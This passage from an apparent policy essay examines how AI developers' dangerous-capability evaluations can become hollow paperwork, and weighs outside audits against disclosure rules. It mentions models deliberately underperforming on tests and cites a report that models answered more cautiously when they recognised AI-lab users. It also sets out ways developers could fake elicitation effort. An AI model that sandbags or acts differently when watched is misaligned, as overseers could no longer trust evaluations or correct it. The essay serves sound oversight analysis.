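Writing the conditions down takes little staff time. The bigger drawback is that it commits the developer while the science is still changing. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons for weighing all the evidence together instead of following a formula. They suggest that developers register an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, which they could later reinterpret openly. That makes registration easier to accept, but it also lets the developer avoid being held to what it registered.

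The simplest way to satisfy the rule on paper is to register something vague. One developer's policy set two of its thresholds at the point where a model provides "material uplift" to an attacker, to be measured by comparing people with and without the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the policy 25% for quantitative thresholds because it never defined how much uplift was material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to fill gaps of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other public tools allow, and adds a criterion for how reliably the model's instructions lead different users to success, but someone still has to choose the numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index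 Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller safety policies that five leading companies had recently published sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

A developer could also register conditions that no current model could meet, such as success on every test at once. An expert would probably notice that, just as they would notice a vague condition. They would have much more trouble noticing that a developer had run the test informally, seen the score, and then registered a threshold slightly above it. The registered document would look like an honest one. Only the dates of the earlier runs would reveal the difference, and those are in the company's logs.

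### A record of effort

The most direct remedy for shallow elicitation is a record of what the team tried, including the exact model version, the active safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts per question, the computing budget and the staff time. STREAM covers most of this. It suggests staff time as a measure of how hard the team tried to get past the model's safeguards, but it doesn't require a staff-time figure for the rest of the elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues do include one in their example answer (six full-time researchers for eight weeks).

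When a report discloses how much effort a test allowed, outsiders can ask whether a real attacker might try harder. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 outside assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, raised this question. Anthropic had concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. One of its tests involved modeling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic disclosed that human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens.

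The reviewers put the cost of a million tokens at $50, using the list price of a related model, and the pay of researchers in the field at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and worried that the test might understate what the model could do. They agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but said they couldn't be certain about the elicitation without more information.

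The Mythos review makes only part of a strong case against the ritual view. A published number gave the reviewers reason for suspicion, but they couldn't show that the budget had lowered the score, and they reported no rerun.

They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, justify it, or publish results showing how the score changes with more computing power. The last request would do the most to settle the matter, because readers need scores at increasing levels of effort to judge whether more effort would have raised the result. STREAM includes an invented results table in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget and the team keeps the best of five answers. The three figures together show that the score was still rising when the team stopped, and a reader who saw only the first would badly underestimate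 the model.

If the scores level off, the team has probably got most of what its method can deliver, but another method might still do better. For example, scores that stop rising with more tokens don't show how well the model would perform if the team fine-tuned it.

The curve can be expensive to produce. If a team doubles the computing budget five times, the six runs together cost 63 times as much as the first. The written record costs less, but Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because those details could help attackers or competitors.

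A developer that wanted to fake effort could count meetings as elicitation time, log forty prompts that differ by a few words, or plot its scores over a range where it already knows the curve is flat. Experts would have a fair chance of catching these tricks if they could read the prompts and some of the model's answers, but little chance if they saw only the totals. Without doing the work, a careless team could easily log many prompts but would find it hard to produce a series that gets steadily better at bringing out the right answer.

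### A list of every test

An elicitation record describes only the tests that a developer chose to publish. To find omitted tests, a regulator would need a list of every test the developer planned or ran, with a result for each or a reason it is missing. In the earlier example, where a developer published one favorable result out of three, such a list would have raised the regulator's estimate from 4% to about 94%.

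STREAM has no such requirement. Its closest requirements are that a developer describe other important evidence behind its conclusion and report results from major variations on a test. McCaslin and colleagues hope that routinely reporting those variations will discourage developers from picking the most favorable one. But the developer decides which other evidence is important, and it could leave out an entire benchmark without losing a point on the ones it reports.

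A company's wording can obscure the difference between all the results it published and all the results it obtained. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions additional evaluations and refers readers to the system card for the "complete publicly reported evaluation results". That phrase covers everything Anthropic published, but it doesn't indicate whether the company ran other tests, and it isn't evidence that the company hid any.

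A list of runs would take little work if the developer's software recorded each one automatically. Deciding what counts as a test is harder. A list with ten thousand entries, most of them broken scripts and five-minute experiments, would make the few that matter hard to find. A rule therefore has to exempt exploratory work, but a team could easily use that exemption to hide an unwelcome result, either by calling a bad run a pilot or by stopping it at 80% and recording a technical fault.

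Registering the planned tests in advance makes it harder to hide a dropped test, because readers can compare the report with the list. One omission blamed on a "configuration error" means little, but a reader might reasonably doubt a developer whose errors all affected tests that were going badly. The list won't include a test that the developer never planned because it suspected the result would be bad, though an outsider who knows the field could still notice that an obvious test is missing.

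### Results with and without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block harmful answers. Testing a model with these safeguards in place measures its knowledge and the safeguards together. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80% of the questions on a benchmark but refuses half of those. If graders count refusals as wrong answers, it scores 40%. A reader might conclude that the model knows too little to be dangerous, even though an attacker who got around the refusals would get correct answers to 80% of the questions.

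*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards fail or someone steals it, while the later ones show whether the safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them.

They illustrated the argument with four models already on the market. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

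| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look alike if a report gives only their knowledge scores. If it gives only compliance scores, o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues called GPT-4o a serious concern because it was both knowledgeable and compliant. They stressed that their cutoffs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance were arbitrary, and that the exercise wasn't a formal safety evaluation.

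At the time, company practice varied widely. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

A second set of results exposes a developer that presents a model's refusals as a lack of capability, or that publishes only the more reassuring set. The extra work is moderate if the developer already has a version of the model without safeguards, though that version needs tight security. Publishing its scores might also help attackers identify which models are worth attacking. At a minimum, Bowen and colleagues would accept a statement of whether the unprotected model crossed a threshold the developer set in advance. This would reveal less to attackers but also give other readers less to check.

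A developer can meet this requirement by testing a weak version of the model without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model not to refuse may also make it less capable. A developer could therefore truthfully report a score without safeguards that understates what the model can do, although readers who see both scores may notice if the version with safeguards did better. The results with safeguards have a similar weakness, because a developer can claim that the safeguards held after only a few half-hearted attacks. For full credit, STREAM therefore requires some account of how hard the team tried to break them.

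### Testing the testers

A positive control tests whether the evaluation team can find a capability that someone else knows is there. One group at the company trains a model to have the capability but hide it under ordinary questioning. The group gives this model to the evaluation team along with several normal ones, and the team runs its usual procedure without knowing which is which. If the team misses the capability, its "below threshold" results for real models deserve little trust.

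STREAM doesn't require a positive control, but one may be the most direct check on shallow elicitation, because it measures whether the procedure works rather than relying on a description of it. In the earlier example of invented developers, the strong procedure caught 90% of dangerous models and the shallow one caught 15%. If a team passes one control, a reader can multiply the odds that its procedure is the strong one by 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. The multiplier was only about 1.05 for a compulsory prompt log that nearly every careless team could imitate.

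The factor of 6 depends on counting every attempt. If each developer can try ten times and publish a single pass, the strong team will almost certainly have a pass to publish. The shallow team's chance is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, if the attempts are independent. The multiplier then falls to 1.00 / 0.80 = 1.25, so the control provides very little evidence. A positive control therefore needs a complete list of attempts as much as the other tests do.

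Developers can also cheat by making the hidden capability easy to find, or by working much harder on the control than on a real model. Even with an honest control, the success rate could overstate how well the testing works, because a capability deliberately trained into a model may be easier to bring out than one that developed in ordinary training.

These controls are difficult to run. A model that reliably helps people make biological weapons is itself a hazard, so developers would probably use a harmless substitute skill, and readers would have to judge how closely it resembles the dangerous one. One success also isn't enough. A team that passes five out of five controls could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Passing twenty out of twenty lowers that limit to 14%.

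### Disagreement and time

Under STREAM, a developer must also state how long its safety team had to consider the final test results before release, preferably as a number, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. McCaslin and colleagues write that in some past releases the team had only hours or days. In their model answer, three of eight team members dissent, one because the attacks on the safeguards may have been too weak. A panel of outside experts then sides with the majority, two to one, and the company decides to re-evaluate the model sooner than planned.

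These disclosures are mainly useful against reports that play down an awkward result. They can also reveal shallow testing, as the dissenter's complaint about weak attacks would. They take almost no effort to write, but people inside the company who know their objections may be published could become more careful about what they object to, or managers could settle disputes before anyone writes them down.

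The requirement is also very easy to meet on paper. A developer can give a complete answer by writing "No notable disagreements arose" and explaining how it would have handled one. An outsider can rarely prove this wrong unless an employee speaks up. A reported length of time is easier to check because the release date is public, but a two-week period may include only two days of actual work. Readers can learn more from a very short reported period than from a long one, because a long one is easy to claim.

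### Details too dangerous to publish

Some of the most useful details are also the most hazardous to publish. A full account of how a team got past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for an attacker, and example questions might reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest. STREAM lets developers withhold such material if they share it with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's attestation in the report. When Reed and colleagues graded real reports, they counted a withheld item as present if an attestation covered it.

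An attestation prevents a developer from using secrecy as a general excuse. It can help against both forms of theater if it covers the right material. The independent party needs biological or chemical expertise, secure facilities and enough time before the release, and few organizations have all of these.

The value of a signed statement about withheld evidence depends heavily on its wording. "We received the elicitation logs" is true even if nobody opened them, whereas "The logs describe methods at least as strong as those we would expect from a skilled attacker" commits the signatory to a judgment. STREAM requires only that the statement be relevant to what the developer withheld, so it leaves room for the weaker wording. A developer could also choose which logs to share, in which case even an honest statement would cover only that selection.

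Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* proposes that an outside assessor should at least see all the non-public data behind the risk determination, get answers to follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions.

### Declaring the assumptions

A developer could adopt every feature described so far and still run a test that has little to do with the danger. To address this problem, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the law should require developers to publish the assumptions that connect their test results to their safety claims, and to justify each one.

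Evaluators must make three assumptions about the model that the developer has just tested: that they have thought of every relevant way it could cause harm, that a model that fails the test would also fail at the dangerous task, and that they have brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

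Requiring developers to declare their assumptions could help expose weak testing. One such assumption is that a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task. Suppose a developer reports that its model does badly at troubleshooting virology experiments and concludes that it can't help a novice make a weapon. That follows only if the novice would need help with troubleshooting. If there is another way to get past the difficult laboratory step, the model could be dangerous and still fail the test. Readers can miss this gap in a report that lists only methods and scores, but if the developer has to write the assumption down, a specialist can dispute it.

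Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these three assumptions for misuse by people, if evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do and can test versions of the model that attackers can't get. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system that acts on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human had considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

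They want outside experts to review the justifications. Development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or the experts find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

This makes the proposal stronger than a reporting standard, but also far more disruptive. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so strict reviewers would halt a good deal of AI development. Companies and governments that wanted to avoid this would have a strong reason to prefer lenient reviewers. A developer could then satisfy the rule with a standard paragraph for each assumption, such as "our elicitation methods reflect those available to a skilled attacker", and reuse it for the next model. Critics could still test that claim, since an outsider who got a much higher score with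 ordinary methods would show it to be wrong. But the outsider may not get access until after the release, and by then the reviewers will have accepted the paragraph.

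## The view that only independent checking works

Most current rules don't require a developer to convince an outside reviewer. The developer writes the safety policy, runs the tests, and decides whether the results cross a threshold. Supporters of independent checking think no reporting template can do much while one company does all three. A template can make the company disclose more, but the company still decides what the results mean and whether to release the model.

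Gallagher describes how this worked at xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

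This case is hard to reconcile with the view that good reports expose weak testing. xAI had set a numerical threshold in advance, and outsiders knew the model's score. They could see that the company had disregarded its own rule, but none of them had the authority to delay the release.

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, ended in much the same way. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "High", and two outside critics argued that the company's policy therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Gallagher points out that no independent body existed to settle the question before the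 release.

The pressure on developers can also affect the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a team under that pressure could easily stop trying to elicit a capability when the score is just below the threshold, and an outside tester with no stake in the release would have less reason to stop there.

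### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on outside checking comes from a randomized experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

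Gujarat had documentation theater even though outside auditors wrote the reports under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking them, and the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

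The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system, which ran for two years, made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
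- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
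| --- | --- | --- |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that re-checkers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the re-checks found that 59% did. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), which is where an auditor would put an invented reading to avoid attention.

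Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28% in a later research summary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

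These numbers give a rough value for L, the likelihood ratio of a clean report. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were over the limit, and auditors reported 29% of all readings as compliant when they weren't. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a violation had about a 65% chance (29/44) of getting a clean report, so L was about 0.65. The same calculation for the new system gives about 0.14. Auditors filled in the same standardized report under both systems, so the improvement didn't come from a better template.

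### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have a similar conflict of interest. Most depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model, and some depend on the developer for money. A regulator could also copy the re-checks. The developer would submit its results, and the regulator would then choose a fifth of the tests at random for a second team to repeat.

The evidence is less clear on which parts of the reform a regulator would need. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect separately, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They argue that the parts support each other. Re-checks alone give an auditor little reason to be honest if plants prefer to hire lenient firms, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. An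 AI law that adopted only one part might therefore achieve much less.

The greatest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI assessment is in the measurement. Gujarat's re-checkers used the same standardized methods as the auditors, so large and systematic disagreements pointed to false reports. In AI assessment, two honest teams can get very different scores from the same model because one is better at elicitation. They can also agree and both be wrong if they use the same weak method. Paying AI auditors to match a re-check could therefore reward them for using conventional methods. Paying them for passing positive controls would be safer, since the regulator would know the right answer.

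Gujarat's regulator also had a legal particulate limit (150 milligrams per cubic meter) and a record of enforcing such limits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to nearly 10% of the plants at least once. A truthful audit gives an AI developer much less reason to change its behavior if the developer sets its own limit and no one can enforce it.

Random assignment would be difficult in AI because the field is so small. Forty-two firms audited the plants in the experiment's first year. The specialized organizations that assess the most advanced AI models together probably employ only a few hundred people, and they serve a handful of developers. An auditor that a regulator assigns to one developer this year may hope for a contract with that developer next year.

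AI models may also behave differently during an audit. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. Unannounced visits helped to expose this. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports a similar problem that has no such remedy. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models changed their behavior depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Newer ones don't, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

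Duflo and colleagues cautioned in 2013 that their results might not apply to other sectors, but in a later summary they called it reasonable to expect similar results from reforms adapted to other audit markets. Their earlier caution seems more appropriate for AI. The experiment shows that incentives can corrupt or fix an audit when there is a reliable way to measure what is being audited, and there isn't yet a reliable way to test for dangerous capabilities.

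### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. They want outside experts to verify developers' safety claims and assess their practices, using secure access to information that the public can't see. They don't expect audits to replace internal testing or regulation. They argue that publishing more information can't be enough by itself, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

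Since audits vary so much in depth, they propose four levels, called AI Assurance Levels, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions with safety filters on or off; limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment |
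| 2 | At least several months; partial access to the model's internals; samples of testing logs; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; full access to all models and to relevant staff and records | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
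| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level 1 audit would do little about documentation theater. The auditors largely take the company's word, and their elicitation may be no deeper than the company's. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests to check its descriptions, attack the model beyond the standard tests, and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. They also read samples of the logs, so they have a fair chance of noticing that a developer ran three tests and published one. They could still miss it if the company controlled which logs they saw.

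Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first level 1 audits. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Levels 3 and 4 weren't feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

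Proponents of independent checking want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound audit of one product can mislead if the company also has an internal model with fewer safeguards or a special version for one customer. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should draw the unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors' standards already provide.

They also want audits to continue after the first report, because a developer can change a model's tools, filters or instructions at any time, and an accurate finding can become misleading within days. Each certificate would therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would no longer be valid if one of them changed materially. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year and again after a release or a serious incident, and would use software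 to watch for faster changes. The field has not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### Who pays the auditor

The plan has many rules on independence. Lead auditors couldn't own shares directly in the company they audit. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on that developer's audits. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing, and their fees couldn't depend on the findings.

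Firms would also have to avoid relying on one client for too much of their income. In other fields the usual limit is 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could always stay below it, because there are so few frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues recognize that a fixed fee doesn't remove the conflict, since an auditor may still soften a finding in the hope of being hired again. Insurers could pay instead, a regulator could run a common fund as in Gujarat, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Level 3 would require payment from someone other than the audited company. For the two levels that are feasible now, they don't choose a payment model, although payment was a central part of what the Gujarat experiment changed. They call for urgent research on the question, with progress by the end of 2026.

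Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. This body could set standards, have a second auditor repeat an audit, and take away a bad auditor's accreditation. Of their safeguards, repeating audits is the most similar to Gujarat's re-checks.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but their organizations would probably gain from a requirement to buy more assessments.

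### What auditors leave out

People who rely on an audit need to know who did it and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for this information. An audit card covers the auditors' expertise and background, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. The auditors must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can publish the card separately or include it in a model report.

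Staufer and colleagues used the format to score 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. A report got 2 points for covering an item thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally, and 0 for leaving it out.

The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for describing how they tested it. The average for access and resources was 0.35, and 13 of the 20 reports gave no information on it. The lowest average, 0.15, was for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid and any conflicts of interest. Twelve reports said something about the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background.

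Outside evaluators did no better on integrity. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero. Readers couldn't tell from the reports whether the evaluators had conflicts of interest, so the scores don't show that they did.

Staufer and colleagues graded only what the reports disclosed, as STREAM does. An auditor could therefore earn full marks by disclosing that the developer had chosen and paid it and given it three days to do the work. Readers would then know to discount the findings, but they would still lack a better audit.

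### What the law requires

By late 2026, American law had begun to require outside audits of AI developers in some places. Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the act also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Virginia passed a law requiring a state commission to study how to license AI auditors.

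California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, which the legal news site Mondaq summarizes. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry and, from January 1, 2029, bars unregistered people from offering or conducting the audits it covers. Auditors can't take a job if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.

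SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because an audit may give a developer some legal protection, the developer has a reason to look for a cheap one. None of the independence rules that Mondaq lists stops the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor.

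On September 18, Newsom issued an order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for approved auditors by May 1, 2027, and open the registry during 2027 (Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline). The order also called for recommendations by November 16, 2026 on stronger measures, such as placing approved auditors inside AI companies and having them verify risk assessments.

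A federal audit requirement was still a proposal in autumn 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on September 15 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal audit mandate. Two weeks later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

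In Europe, the Code of Practice already requires developers that sign it to have independent evaluators test their models, unless they cannot find qualified ones. Because so few evaluators are available, some developers may be able to use that exception.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. The company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it couldn't remove a finding for being unfavorable. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment. These pledges offer deeper access than most evaluators have had, but the companies can withdraw them.

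### When audits become ritual

Auditors can also treat checking as a formality, which was Power's original complaint about them. Auditors in Gujarat did so for years under rules that looked rigorous. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in finance, where the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard showed the risk of auditors depending on a few large clients.

The Gujarat experiment is also the best reply to this objection, because the reform made a ritual audit informative again, partly by having someone repeat the measurements. An AI auditor who reruns a test with better prompts can likewise learn something about the model that checking the records alone could not reveal. But the experiment lasted only two years, too short to show whether auditors and plants would eventually have learned to get around the new system.

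Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and elicitation methods. California's law requires less. It defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and an auditor could do much of that assessment by reading documents.

Closer contact with the company could make evaluators less willing to criticize it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors with a desk at the company will make friends there and find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Daily contact lets an evaluator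 find out how little elicitation took place, but it could also make that harder to write down. Rotating evaluators might help if there were enough of them.

Even an independent auditor can certify compliance with an empty standard. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the document it wrote to comply with California's SB 53, because she thinks the company designed the document to be easy to follow. Nobody has run that audit, but the same logic applies to any developer that writes its own rules. If a policy promises only "appropriate" elicitation, an auditor can truthfully confirm that the company did what it considered appropriate.

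Gallagher prefers the model of American accounting, in which an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards and that existing regulations contain few. Their auditors would also compare a company with the best practice in the industry, which helps only if someone in the industry tests well.

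Gujarat's re-checkers didn't face this problem because the law already set pollution limits. For AI, someone other than the developer would have to set a limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon, and decide how hard testers must try to get that help before they report that the model stays below the limit. Without those decisions, an auditor could still confirm that a developer ran the tests it described and published the results. That would address selective reporting, but a developer could still pass the audit with shallow tests.

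## The view that flexible disclosure is worth its weaknesses

Supporters of flexible disclosure don't want lawmakers to decide how hard testers must try, at least not yet. They would let each developer design its own tests, but require it to publish the methods and results and penalize it for false statements. They accept that some reports will be hollow, but think it would be worse if companies published nothing, or if the law required a test that soon measured the wrong thing.

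In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make the case for flexible disclosure. They argue that AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits leaves the public exposed. They favor a law that generates evidence for later rules. Lawmakers would trust companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and would give government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. The slogan comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill.

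Some contributors to the Carnegie report now work for companies that its proposals would regulate. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Both finished their work on the Carnegie report before they moved.

### Why not write the tests into law

Ball has argued that SB 53, California's disclosure law, may be stronger because it prescribes so little. By Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead.

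The early cybersecurity tests of GPT-4 Turbo, in which better scaffolding raised the score from 5% to 71%, illustrate his point. If a legislature had prescribed the weaker procedure, a developer could have kept reporting 5% until the legislature changed the law. A developer that tried harder would have done extra work and had a more alarming score to report.

SB 53 does contain one technical number, which may become outdated. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match a model trained at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

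This is a good argument against putting a particular test in a statute. It is weaker against letting an agency set and revise standards, which is what Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants from any federal law. It also doesn't rule out a general minimum, such as a duty to use elicitation at least as strong as the best public methods.

### Volkswagen and the prescribed test

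Companies can also cheat on a prescribed test. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory on a fixed driving cycle. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this cycle from cues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

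The test was easy to cheat because the engineers knew exactly what the car would go through. An AI developer that knew the questions on a compulsory biology test could train its model to do badly on them without removing the rest of the model's knowledge of biology.

But the Volkswagen case gives flexible disclosure only limited support, because the company had to break the law to pass the prescribed test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and comparing their readings with the legal limit. If Volkswagen had been free to choose its own test, it could have picked a gentle drive on a warm day, described it accurately and broken no rule. The European Union responded to the scandal by keeping a laboratory test and adding one on public roads, where conditions are harder to predict. This suggests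 that regulators should make prescribed tests less predictable rather than let manufacturers choose their own.

### What California requires

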